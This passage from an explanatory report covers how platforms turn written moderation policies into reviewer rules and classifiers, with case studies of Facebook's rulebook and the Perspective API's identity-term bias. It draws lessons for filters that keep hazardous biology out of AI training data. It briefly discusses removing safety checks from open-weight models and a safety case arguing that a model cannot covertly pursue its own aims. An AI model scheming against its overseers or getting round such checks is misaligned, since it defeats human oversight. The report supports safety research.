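# Turning written policies into enforcement classifiers: content moderation precedents and what they predict for hazardous-knowledge filters

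## From a written policy to an automatic filter

Content moderation is finding posts that break an online platform's rules and acting on them, by deleting a post, hiding it or suspending the person who wrote it. These rules have grown to thousands of words. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policies, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. No reviewer can check every post against every clause of policies this long, and the big platforms increasingly leave the work to software.

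Developers of AI models have adopted similar tools to identify text containing dangerous technical knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons, and to keep a model from learning it or passing it on. Like content moderators, they must turn a written rule about what is not allowed into something a computer can apply to millions of documents.

### One rule, five steps

Turning a written policy into a filter usually takes five steps. A platform writes a policy. Its staff expand the policy into reviewer guidelines, which give specific instructions for judging single items. People apply the guidelines to a sample of items and label each one as violating or not. Engineers then either use those labels to train a classifier, a model that scores new items, or write a blocklist, a list of words that trigger the filter whenever they appear. Finally, somebody picks a threshold, the score above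 which the system acts. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, call this translation "operationalization". Some newer systems skip the middle steps and give the policy directly to a language model.

Wikipedia has a rule against personal attacks: "Do not make personal attacks anywhere in Wikipedia." In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) used comments from the site's discussion pages to turn this rule into a classifier with a threshold. They did this to measure how common attacks were and did not delete anything, but a platform building a filter would face the same choices.

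The written policy forbids attacks, and editors who make them risk a block. It leaves many cases open, such as whether a sarcastic remark about someone's spelling counts as an attack, or whether a comment that repeats an insult to complain about it does.

Guidelines are meant to close such gaps. A large platform would write pages of them, but Wulczyn and colleagues used a single question, whether the comment contains "a personal attack or harassment". Annotators ticked boxes to show whether the attack was aimed at the recipient, aimed at a third party, only reported or quoted, of some other kind, or absent. The question differs slightly from the rule because it adds "harassment". The study also didn't use the box for quoted attacks, so a user who reported somebody else's insult seems to have counted as an attacker. The researchers had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the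 one on which people agreed most. This is a sensible way to get consistent answers, but it doesn't ensure that the question matches the policy.

For the labels, Wulczyn and colleagues drew 37,611 comments at random and found that only 0.9% were attacks, too few to teach a classifier much. They added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. At least ten paid online workers, who had passed a short test, judged each comment. Their agreement was modest, at 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If seven workers in ten see an attack, the label can be either "attack" or 0.7. Training on the fractions produced a better classifier than training on the majority's verdict, even when the task was to predict the majority's view.

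The reliability of labels also depends on who makes them. The Trust & Safety Professional Association rates trained moderators as the most reliable source and user reports as less reliable, partly because some people file false reports to harass others.

The classifier in the Wikipedia study learned from short runs of characters, which handle misspelled swearing better than whole words do. It saw only the text of the comment, not the surrounding conversation or the author's history. On the researchers' test, it predicted the crowd's opinion about as well as the combined judgments of three workers. It therefore approximates the crowd's reading of the question, which is two steps removed from Wikipedia's rule. A blocklist would have cost less and needed no labels, but it would have missed every insult that uses ordinary words and flagged comments that only report an insult, such as "he called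 me an idiot".

The classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. The researchers set the threshold for an attack at 0.425, where wrongly flagged comments and missed attacks balance out, because they wanted an accurate total. A platform that deletes comments may care more about one error than the other, and it can use several thresholds at once. In TSPA's illustration, software removes anything that scores above 0.99 and sends anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to a person. These thresholds determine how many acceptable comments the platform is willing to flag wrongly to catch one that breaks the rules, but the written policy doesn't state them.

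### Counting the errors

A filter can go wrong in two ways. Over-removal means acting on an item that the policy allows, which statisticians call a false positive (FP). A miss means leaving in place an item that the policy forbids, a false negative (FN). With TP, for true positives, as the number of items the filter rightly acted on, the standard measures are:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the filter's actions that were right;
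- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of all violations that the filter caught;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are.

Suppose 10,000 comments contain 100 insults, and two filters go over them.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments acted on | 80 | 125 |
| Insults caught (TP) | 60 | 75 |
| Over-removals (FP) | 20 | 50 |
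| Misses (FN) | 40 | 25 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Filters A and B have identical F1 scores, but B removes more than twice as many harmless comments, and A lets through 15 more insults. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) objects to reporting only a summary score because it hides whether a platform removes too much or too little. The paper is more critical of plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, which the EU's Digital Services Act seems to ask platforms to report. Filter A is 99.4% accurate, but a filter that never removed anything would still be 99% accurate.

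Rarity can also make a low false-positive rate misleading. At its chosen threshold, the Wikipedia classifier flagged just 0.34% of harmless comments, but more than a third of the comments it flagged were harmless (a precision of 0.63), because harmless comments outnumber attacks by about a hundred to one. The same problem affects any filter that looks for something rare.

A deployed moderation system can strongly favor avoiding wrongful flags over catching violations. Majumdar and colleagues tested Bluesky's own moderation on 1,000 random posts, 2.7% of which human reviewers judged unsafe. Every post it flagged was unsafe, but it missed nearly nine in ten of the unsafe posts (precision 1.00, recall 0.12, F1 0.22). The platform's caution in flagging is clear, though the recall figure is rough because the sample had so few unsafe posts. Some of the apparent misses may also reflect different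 readings of the rules, since the researchers did their own labeling under Bluesky's categories.

Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. A reviewer can check precision by rereading what the filter removed, but checking recall requires finding the violations that nobody flagged. If 1% of items violate the policy, a reviewer must read about 10,000 random items to find 100 violations. Wei and colleagues show that sampling more heavily where a classifier gives high scores reduces this work, but a developer usually still knows less about what a filter missed than about what it removed.

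### Shortcuts and drift

These figures don't explain why the errors fall where they do. A frequent cause is a shortcut, a surface feature such as a word or a dialect that a filter relies on because it correlated with violations in the data, although the policy does not name it. TSPA gives the example of a spam classifier that learns the format of one prolific spammer's email addresses. It performs well until the spammer changes the format, and meanwhile it penalizes anyone whose address looks similar. Shortcuts make errors cluster. At a precision of 0.9, a tenth of the flagged items are flagged wrongly, and this is a different problem when they all involve one group of people or one subject than when they are scattered at random. The best-known cases are clustered, including the high toxicity scores that the Perspective API, a public comment-scoring service, gave to sentences naming minority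 identities, and the word blocklist used to filter C4, a web corpus for training language models.

Drift is the wider term for any gap between the written policy and what the filter does. It can arise while the policy is being turned into a filter, so that it is present from the first day. Wulczyn and colleagues suspected this of their own work because they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's editors. Drift can also develop later, in a filter that was faithful at first. People find new ways to insult each other, and TSPA treats a gradual loss of performance as unavoidable for categories such as spam and hate speech. Companies also revise their guidelines, but Palla and colleagues note that they often find it impractical to relabel old data, so the next classifier learns partly from labels made under the old rules.

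Fresh labels can correct drift that developed over time, but they won't correct drift introduced in translation if the labelers work from the same skewed question. The filter's test scores won't reveal the problem either, because the test labels are skewed in the same way.

### Filters for hazardous knowledge

A hazardous-knowledge filter finds text that contains dangerous technical knowledge. Developers can use it to delete hazardous documents from a language model's training data before training starts. They can also use it to check users' requests and the model's answers during live use, and block some of them.

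Filters on live use depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can check every exchange. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone who downloads them can remove the checks and train the model further. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that earlier attempts to train a finished model to withhold knowledge failed within a few hundred steps of such further training. Filtering the training data, as they did for biology, is appealing because it leaves much less hidden knowledge for someone tampering with the model to recover.

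Developers' second motive is to be able to argue that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if its developer deploys it in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four families. The simplest rests on a claim, here called an inability claim, that the model is safe in some respect because it lacks the knowledge or skill to do the harm. The claim has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the model runs on unmonitored servers. To support it, testers work out how someone could cause the harm with the model's help, design stand-in tasks for the steps the model would have to complete, and show that it fails them even after extra training on those tasks. They must also argue that they have thought of roughly the same strategies as a determined attacker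 would. A filter on live use cannot support an inability claim, because it restricts what users can get from the model without removing the ability. Clymer and colleagues class an argument based on such a filter as a control argument.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro already relies on an inability argument, claiming that the model could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers explain that such harm would require both great stealth and a good grasp of the model's own situation, and that tests indicated Gemini lacked at least one of them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues expect inability arguments to support early safety cases but to stop working once models become capable enough to cross the danger thresholds. Filtering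 the training data is one way to keep a model unable to do harm in a single subject while it improves at everything else.

A miss matters so much because the claim is that the model cannot do something, and each hazardous document that gets through the filter is a chance for it to learn how. On a social platform, users can report a missed post and moderators can remove it the next day. Removing what a trained model learned from a document is harder, and once the weights are public, the copies cannot be recalled. How many misses would undo the claim is an empirical question, and a single paper may teach a model almost nothing. But O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from only a small subset of their training documents. If they are right, filtering can work, but for the same reason a modest number of misses in that subset could defeat it. The claim also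 covers only what the model itself has learned. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Over-removal does a different kind of harm. Much of the knowledge in question is dual-use, meaning that it serves vaccine research as well as weapons, so a model trained without the virology will be less useful to virologists. No one appeals the removal of a training document, so the loss can go unnoticed. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this loss and designed their filters to err on the side of removing too much, the reverse of the balance that Majumdar and colleagues found at Bluesky. O'Brien and colleagues also did not start from a written policy. They say they did not confront the problem of drawing the line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge, and they instead took an existing set of test questions about risky biology as their target.

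Content moderation has a long public record of errors, and outside researchers have traced many of them to a particular step. Hazardous-knowledge filters have almost no such record. By 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The moderation record may help predict how hazardous-knowledge filters will fail, since both kinds of filter use much the same machinery, including blocklists and thresholds. But they detect different things. Whether a remark is an insult depends on who says it to whom, while a laboratory protocol works or fails regardless of the speaker.

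## How general standards become reviewer guidelines

A platform that forbids hateful posts must decide how much judgment to leave to the people who review them. Lawyers treat this as a choice between a standard and a rule. A standard states an aim and lets the person applying it decide which cases it covers, as in "no hateful content" or, for drivers, "don't drive too fast". A rule names in advance the facts that decide a case, which anyone can check, as in "no calls for violence against these listed groups" or a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. People who write reviewer guidelines spend much of their effort turning standards into rules.

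### Why rules miss their purpose

A sensible reviewer can apply a standard to a case its writers never imagined. But two reviewers may reach opposite verdicts on the same post, and a prejudiced one can easily pass off bias as judgment. A rule is easier to apply and leaves less room for whims, but it never fits its purpose exactly. A speed limit is meant to prevent dangerous driving, and speed is only a rough sign of danger. Police can fine a careful driver doing 70 on an empty road, while a driver doing 60 in thick fog stays within the limit. Lawyers call such a rule over-inclusive because it catches the careful driver, and under-inclusive because it spares the reckless one.

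The harm in a post depends on who wrote it, whom it is about, what the two have said to each other before and how readers will take it, but a rule about speech has to rely on a few features that a reviewer can see on the screen. Unless those features match the harm exactly, the rule will cover some harmless posts and miss some harmful ones. Writers can add an exception to spare the harmless posts, but the exception is also a rule, so some harmful posts will fit its wording.

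A reviewer can therefore follow the guidelines perfectly and still delete a post that the written policy was never meant to forbid. This drift from the policy exists before labeling begins.

The same choice arises with hazardous knowledge. A ban on "text that would materially help someone build a biological weapon" is a standard that takes an expert to apply, while a ban on "text that names one of these pathogens and describes how to grow it" is a rule that a clerk could apply. The rule would block a good deal of vaccine research and miss instructions for growing a pathogen that don't name it.

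### Facebook's rule book

In 2008 Facebook's rules for reviewers filled a single page. *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017), a ProPublica investigation, reports that the page listed things to delete, such as nudity and images of Hitler, and ended by telling reviewers to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable. Most reviewers were then young graduates working near the company's Californian headquarters, and most users were American students, so a reviewer's discomfort was probably a fair guide to what users would object to.

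That changed as Facebook spread abroad and began sending review work to contractors, with offices in Dublin from 2009 and Hyderabad from 2010. Dave Willner, who joined the content team in 2008 and later ran it, said that forty college students told to delete all racist speech would not agree on what was racist. He set out to replace terms that required judgment with things a reviewer could see. His example was that reviewers could enforce a ban on photos of orange hats but not one on photos of ugly clothes. By the time he left in 2013, the page had grown into a 15,000-word book. YouTube's rules also grew, from a one-page list in 2006 to a booklet that its staff kept revising, often by adding exceptions.

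Facebook's rule on threats shows how a general standard became a reviewer guideline. The standard was to remove credible threats. Jud Hoffman, who managed global policy, and his team broke credibility down into four details: time, place, method and target. Reviewers had to remove any post that gave at least three of them. Guidelines that leaked from a contractor in 2012 counted a plan to stab a named woman at a fraternity party as credible, but not a promise to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve. The rule is quick to apply, and two reviewers would usually reach the same decision. But it allows a post in which a man tells his former wife that he will strangle her, because he gives only a target and a method.

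When reviewers could not see the relevant facts, the team had to assume them. Bullying usually involves a history between two people and a difference in power, and a reviewer sees neither. Facebook decided to remove a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they disliked it. Hoffman was sure some people exploited this rule.

The company also saw early on what happens when a standard stays in the guidelines. Around 2010 a newly trained team in India received a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, ending with a general instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two wrong removals jumped, because the team was deleting pictures of open-mouthed kissing. This is Hoffman's recollection of one team, and the removals were wrong by the norms of an American company. But it fits Willner's diagnosis, since the reviewers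 sincerely applied the standard as they understood it.

In 2017, Guardian reporters obtained a much larger set of guidelines, including more than 100 training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts, according to their report as republished in The Irish Times, *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*. Reviewers often had about ten seconds to decide, according to The Star's summary of the Guardian's findings, *Facebook leaked documents show types of content it allows* (2017). Reviewers can't weigh the aims of a hate speech policy in that time, which is a strong practical argument for rules.

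The same documents also show the drawbacks of rules. Inforrm (2017), a blog on media law, pointed out that reviewers were to remove a post calling for someone to shoot Donald Trump but could leave up instructions for breaking a woman's neck. This distinction makes sense if the rule is about threats to identifiable people, with extra protection for heads of state, as in the 2012 guidelines, but much less sense if the aim is to keep violence against women off the site.

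### White men, female drivers and black children

The best-known page of the leaked guidelines, from the ProPublica investigation, is a training slide showing three groups: female drivers, black children and white men. The Fader's *Leaked Facebook Censorship Rules Favor Protecting White Men Over Black Children* (2017) reports the question as "Which of these subsets do we protect?" and the printed answer as white men. ProPublica redrew the slides for publication, and Facebook told its reporters that the wording might have changed slightly since.

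Reviewers followed three steps. First, they checked that the post contained an attack, such as a slur, a curse or a call for violence. Next, they split the target into its traits and looked each one up. Facebook protected race, ethnicity, national origin, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, religious affiliation, and serious disability or disease. Gizmodo's *Leaked Facebook Rules Reveal Why It Won’t Protect Black Children* lists traits that Facebook did not protect, including age, occupation, social class, appearance and political ideology. Finally, reviewers treated the group as protected if all its traits were protected. Otherwise, it was a "subset", and users had much more freedom to attack it.

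The table applies this formula to the three groups, a fourth from ProPublica's report and an invented fifth. The last column applies the obvious alternative, under which one protected trait is enough.

| Target of the attack | Traits | Every trait must be on the list (Facebook) | One listed trait is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | race, sex | protected | protected |
| Black children | race, age | not protected | protected |
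| Female drivers | sex, driving | not protected | protected |
| Radicalized Muslims | religion, being radicalized | not protected | protected |
| Russian oligarchs | national origin, wealth | not protected | protected |

Facebook's formula protected black people but not black children, even though every black child is a black person. Nobody seems to have intended this. The company wrote a general rule to fit a harmless example. A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that the company left subsets out because some of them, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive, and its default was to allow speech.

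The rule affected real posts. Clay Higgins, a US congressman, wrote of "radicalized" Muslims, "Hunt them, identify them, and kill them," and Facebook left the post up because he had named a subset. Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people are racist. Facebook deleted her post and disabled her account for seven days. (Gizmodo read the slides as still forbidding calls for violence against subsets, which is hard to square with the Higgins case.)

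The alternative formula would have protected black children, but it would also have forbidden a good deal of ordinary political abuse, including insults aimed at Russian oligarchs. Neither formula has the reviewer ask whether the writer is attacking people because of the protected trait. Someone who insults black children is very likely thinking of their race, while someone who insults Russian oligarchs is probably thinking of their money. Most people would see that difference at once, but seeing it takes judgment, which the rule was meant to avoid.

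Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, defended the approach to ProPublica, saying that people around the world have very different ideas of what is acceptable, so the policies cannot always produce perfect outcomes. Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected that rules blind to color protect "the people who least need it". Better training would not settle this dispute, because Citron objects to which groups the rule protects even when every reviewer applies the slide correctly, while Bickert's answer concerns whether reviewers everywhere apply the same rule.

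Other rules in the documents also reflect a wish to avoid judgment. Facebook once banned praise for violent resistance to the occupation of a recognized state because, as Willner put it, the company did not want to decide who was a freedom fighter. ProPublica links the rule to deleted posts by activists and journalists in places such as Kashmir, Palestine and Western Sahara, and Facebook later dropped the rule. The company also gave migrants partial protection, under which users could call them "filthy" but not "filth". A reviewer can apply that distinction by checking whether the word is an adjective or a noun, though the two words may feel the same to a migrant who reads the post.

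Some bad outcomes did not come from the rules. Leslie Mac, who runs a subscription service for supporters of black activism, lost access to her Facebook account over a post telling white people that their silence about racism was violence. The post does not appear to have broken any rule, and Facebook restored her account after a news site wrote about it. Reviewers worked with rules, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could still apply a general standard. He allowed Trump's 2015 post calling for a halt to Muslims entering the United States as part of political debate, although it appeared to break the ban on calls to exclude a religious group.

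### How long the policies are now

Facebook eventually published a version of its rules. *Here's What Facebook Won't Let You Post* described it as a bulleted list of nearly 8,000 words covering more than 20 offenses, detailed enough to specify which ways of handling a baby may not appear in a video. Majumdar and colleagues count more than three times as many words in Meta's current policy, though the two figures may not cover the same documents.

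Their count divides the words in each policy into a description of what is forbidden (the what), the reasons for forbidding it (the why) and detailed instructions for enforcing it (the how).

| Platform | What | Why | How | Total words | Share of "how" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 242 | 1,574 | 1,198 | 3,014 | 40% |
| X | 423 | 2,668 | 6,321 | 9,412 | 67% |
| TikTok | 2,810 | 1,993 | 5,840 | 10,643 | 55% |
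| Meta | 1,854 | 3,156 | 21,288 | 26,298 | 81% |

Meta's policy uses about twice as many words as Bluesky's to give its reasons, but nearly eighteen times as many to describe enforcement. Most of the extra length in a longer policy is in the rules and exceptions.

The researchers assembled the "how" text in Bluesky's row themselves, largely from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses, because the company does not publish the rules its human moderators follow. They found no detailed scope for rudeness, intolerance and threats, which Bluesky leaves to human moderators and where reviewers most need guidance, so they could add only short notes.

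### Measuring whether reviewers agree

Companies test a guideline by having several people judge the same item independently and counting how often their verdicts match, a measure called inter-rater agreement. Facebook did this in its daily work, sending the same post to more than one reviewer and passing it to a supervisor if they disagreed. Guideline writers use the measure to find unclear passages. Palla and colleagues describe annotators inventing scenarios and edge cases to test a draft before anyone enforces it.

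The plain percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading, because two people who label almost everything "fine" will match most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two labelers, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items they agreed on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is interpreted on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

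In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers labeled all 4,000 posts and reached a kappa of 0.813, which is high for this kind of work. They agreed on 96.9% of the 1,000 randomly drawn posts, but only 2.7% of those posts were ultimately labeled unsafe. If each researcher flagged about that share, chance alone would produce 94.7% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.4. Kappa was higher for the whole set because the researchers had deliberately filled much of it with likely violations. Reviewers can therefore agree closely on a test set with many violations and still disagree often about the few that appear in ordinary traffic.

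The high agreement is also partly due to preparation. The two researchers had first labeled 100 posts, discussed every disagreement and written a shared codebook with explicit decisions for awkward cases such as artistic nudity and political criticism. They continued to refine it after labeling the random posts. Two people who had only Bluesky's text and hadn't discussed it would probably agree less. Most of the remaining disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats.

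Two of the researchers later judged which of two language models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, and their kappa was only 0.27. Some drop was inevitable because selecting these posts had selected hard cases. The task had also changed. The researchers were now choosing the better of two readings, and the policy gives no instructions for doing that.

Low agreement can therefore mean different things depending on the annotators' task. Under some guidelines, annotators give their own view, such as whether they personally find a post hateful, which Röttger and co-authors call descriptive labeling. In what they call prescriptive labeling, annotators apply one given reading whatever they think themselves. If three annotators in ten dissent in a descriptive task, the dissent shows how people see the post, and an engineer may want to keep it. In a prescriptive task,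 the same split means that the guideline has a gap or that some annotators have misread it, and somebody should fix the cause.

Wulczyn and colleagues asked annotators a nearly descriptive question about personal attacks on Wikipedia, which helps explain why the annotators agreed only modestly. The question suited a study of how common attacks are, but an enforcement filter built the same way would apply the annotators' views as if they were the platform's policy.

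Reviewers may all read a guideline the same way and still defeat the policy's purpose. Every reviewer who had learned Facebook's slide would give the same answer about black children, so the rule would score almost perfectly on agreement.

### Rewording a policy to find its gaps

Willner later helped develop a small language model that applies whatever written policy it receives. To train it, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, needed policies clear enough that readers working independently would reach the same verdict. "Prohibit offensive content about protected groups" was unsuitable because a model could apply it using a general sense of what people find offensive. They wanted policies that define violence and list the protected groups, so that the model would have to rely on the policy's wording.

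Their threshold was an F1 score of at least 0.9 between labelers. F1 normally compares a filter's output with the correct answers, but it can also compare two labelers by treating one labeler's answers as correct. The score is the same whichever labeler is chosen. If each flags 100 items and 90 of those are the same, the F1 is 0.9. Items that neither flags do not count, so the score does not rise just because violations are rare.

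To find unclear wording in a draft policy, the team reworded it and looked for verdicts that changed. They wrote the policy by hand and asked a language model to paraphrase it in words as different as possible while keeping the meaning. After light corrections, an automatic labeling tool built on GPT-4 labeled the same posts under each version. The researchers read only the posts whose labels differed because of a vague word or a missing definition, and revised the draft to fix the problem. They repeated the process with a new paraphrase each time until agreement between the two sets of labels reached 0.9.

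The method takes few resources and directs people to the sentences that need attention. But it does not quite test the threshold, because Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy by agreement among people, while the loop compared one AI tool with itself under two wordings. If the tool fills a gap in the policy with the same assumption both times, the labels match and the gap stays hidden. Two human readers with different assumptions might have exposed it. The method also does not test whether a policy is sensible, which the authors say is immaterial for training purposes.

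They also limited their policies to English text and yes-or-no answers, and avoided any criterion that required information beyond the post or a subjective reading of it, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended. They kept to subjects they could judge from the meaning of the words, including hate speech, violent threats and drug sales, and warned that highly subjective categories might never reach 0.9. This is a fair choice for building a training set, but misinformation and fraud depend on facts outside the post, and many of the hardest moderation disputes are about what the author meant.

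### Two hard cases

One of the most famous photographs of the Vietnam War shows a naked girl running from a napalm attack. A rule against nudity clearly requires reviewers to delete it. Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who spent two years studying how technology companies moderate content, told ProPublica that Facebook had probably deleted it thousands of times. The company relented in 2016, after Norway's leading newspaper printed a front-page open letter to Zuckerberg. Facebook had adopted its nudity ban partly to avoid the trouble with law enforcement that its rival MySpace had over sexual predators, and the photograph has nothing to do with that concern.

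The guidelines leaked in 2017 treated violence differently. Reviewers could take no action, mark an item as disturbing or remove it. Morris (2017), in *Facebook’s Content Screening Guidelines Leaked*, reports that videos of violent deaths generally stayed up, marked as disturbing, because they help to inform the public. If the girl had been clothed, reviewers would have judged the image only for violence, and it would probably have stayed up.

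Exceptions are hard to write as rules. "Except newsworthy images" is itself a standard, so reviewers will disagree about what it covers. A list of approved photographs is a rule, but it can't include photographs of future wars. Willner found the same problem with art, which no reviewer can detect as a property of an image. Bluesky uses a milder penalty. Its nudity label covers editorial images with no sexual intent, but its guidelines welcome journalism that carries the right label, so the photograph would probably stay up with a warning. The rule is still over-inclusive, but catching the wrong image does much less harm.

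A slur quoted to condemn it raises a different difficulty, because the words may be identical to the abuse. Hoffman said that Facebook could not simply ban the most notorious American racial slur, since that would also silence black users, and that context mattered too much for an objective rule to be easy to write. Banning the word outright would delete a victim's account of having it shouted at her. Banning it only when the author means it as an insult would serve the policy's purpose much better, but that rule depends on intent, which Chakrabarti and colleagues kept out of their policies.

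Reviewers sometimes get intent wrong. After Russia occupied Crimea in 2014, Facebook admitted that it had removed some Ukrainian posts whose hateful-looking language was ironic, and restored them. Guideline writers usually respond by naming visible signs of intent. The 2012 guidelines told reviewers to remove a swastika unless the caption or other content suggested that the user was not promoting it. For a slur, the signs might be quotation marks, a named speaker or a sentence of disapproval. A reviewer can check for all of these in ten seconds. Most victims who quote a slur would keep their posts, but a victim who gives only the word, without comment, would still lose hers. A bigot who learns about the exception could also evade the rule by putting his insult in quotation marks.

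## Labels and learned shortcuts: the Perspective API and identity terms

A classifier learns from labeled examples rather than written exceptions, so it can tell an insulting use of a word from a harmless one only if the examples show the difference. The best-documented case in which they did not is the Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for "toxicity". Jigsaw, a technology incubator inside Google, launched it in February 2017 with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, and newspapers including The New York Times and El País adopted it.

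### The question behind the labels

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, a 2017 paper by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a ...". This is a standard rather than a rule, because it lists no words or targets and leaves each labeler to imagine who might leave. It also isn't any platform's written policy. A newspaper that allows swearing and one that forbids it get the same score for the same comment, and each can only choose its own threshold.

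Jigsaw asked 5,000 crowd workers to label about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, which Wulczyn and colleagues had used to study personal attacks. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) lists the four answers in the API's rating guidelines: "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Workers saw the text of each comment but nothing about its author.

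### Scores for harmless sentences

Users soon found that the API gave high scores to harmless sentences that named a group of people. Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, list scores from August 2017, including these:

| Words in the gap | "I am a … man" | "I am a … woman" |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| white | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| black | 0.80 | 0.85 |
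| gay black | 0.82 | 0.87 |

None of these sentences would make a reasonable person leave a discussion. A site that removed everything scoring 0.8 or more would have deleted all four sentences containing "black" and kept "I am a man". The effects of the words don't simply add up, since "woman" scores 0.22 above "man" but "gay woman" only 0.09 above "gay man". The word "white" also raised the score a great deal, so the model wasn't reacting only to minorities. (The paper lists "I am a gay white woman" twice, with scores of 0.78 and 0.80, so one of its rows is probably mislabeled.)

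The harm such scores do depends on how a site uses them. Dixon and colleagues describe a site that holds all comments for review and uses the scores to decide which ones its moderators read first. Harmless comments containing "gay" would then be reviewed early and appear sooner than others. If the site instead deletes high-scoring comments automatically, the same scores make it hard to discuss being gay there.

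### How the model learned the word

Jigsaw traced the problem to the comments themselves, not to prejudiced workers labeling harmless comments about gay people as toxic. According to Jiang and Vosoughi's summary of Jigsaw's training material for engineers, most of the labels on comments with identity terms were correct in context. On the talk pages, "gay" appeared largely in insults, which the workers rightly labeled as toxic.

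Dixon and colleagues measured the skew by listing 51 identity terms and comparing how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% |
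| black | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% |

In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the 127,820 training comments had the same share, about 12,300 of them were toxic. About 370 of those toxic comments (3%) contained "gay", as did about 640 (0.5%) of all the training comments. By this rough estimate, nearly six in ten training comments with the word were toxic, compared with about one in ten overall, and the model had only about 270 harmless examples of the word to learn from.

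Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the labeled comments. Raising the score of any comment that contained "gay" corrected more errors than it caused, so the model kept the association. The researchers used a type of neural network that can take account of the words around a term, but it learns to do so only if the association produces enough errors, and 270 harmless comments were too few. The model could learn this shortcut even if nearly all the labels were correct.

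Comment length made this worse, because toxic comments tend to be short and the skew in identity terms was greatest among short comments. "I am a gay man" is only five words, so it resembled the toxic comments in both its length and its use of "gay."

Word counts don't explain every score in the 2017 list. "Black" was only slightly more common in toxic comments than in comments generally, yet "I am a black man" scored well above "I am a gay man". The counts combine comments of all lengths and cover single words, not phrases such as "black man". The public API may also have learned from other data. Counting words is a quick way to find likely shortcuts, but it doesn't reliably predict which sentences a model will get wrong.

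### Repairing the sample

Dixon and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut without changing any labels. For the terms most overrepresented in toxic comments, they added harmless text containing the term until the proportion of toxic text among examples with that term matched the proportion in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments. Because the original problem was a shortage of harmless comments with these words, they used passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed would not contain insults. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were harmless.

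They added 4,620 passages in total. By the estimate above, it would have taken about 3,200 to bring the toxic share for "gay" alone down to one in ten.

They then compared three models, each trained ten times to average out chance differences. One was trained on the original comments, one on the balanced set, and one on the original comments plus 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. The third model was a control to check whether any improvement came just from having more text.

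The comparison used AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the model ranks every toxic comment above every harmless one, and random scores would give 0.5. Unlike precision and recall, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

| Training data | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on sentences with identity terms |
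|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Plus random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Plus balancing passages | 0.959 | 0.960 |

Balancing improved the scores for sentences with identity terms and barely reduced performance on ordinary comments. Adding random text didn't help, so the gain came from the choice of passages. The gain looks small, probably because the figure combines dozens of terms, most of which had little bias to remove.

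This repair works when someone suspects that the classifier is reacting to a particular word and can easily find harmless text containing it. Such text should be easy to find for a hazardous-biology filter that has learned to react to a pathogen's name, since medical textbooks and journals are full of harmless passages that name pathogens.

### Testing by swapping a word

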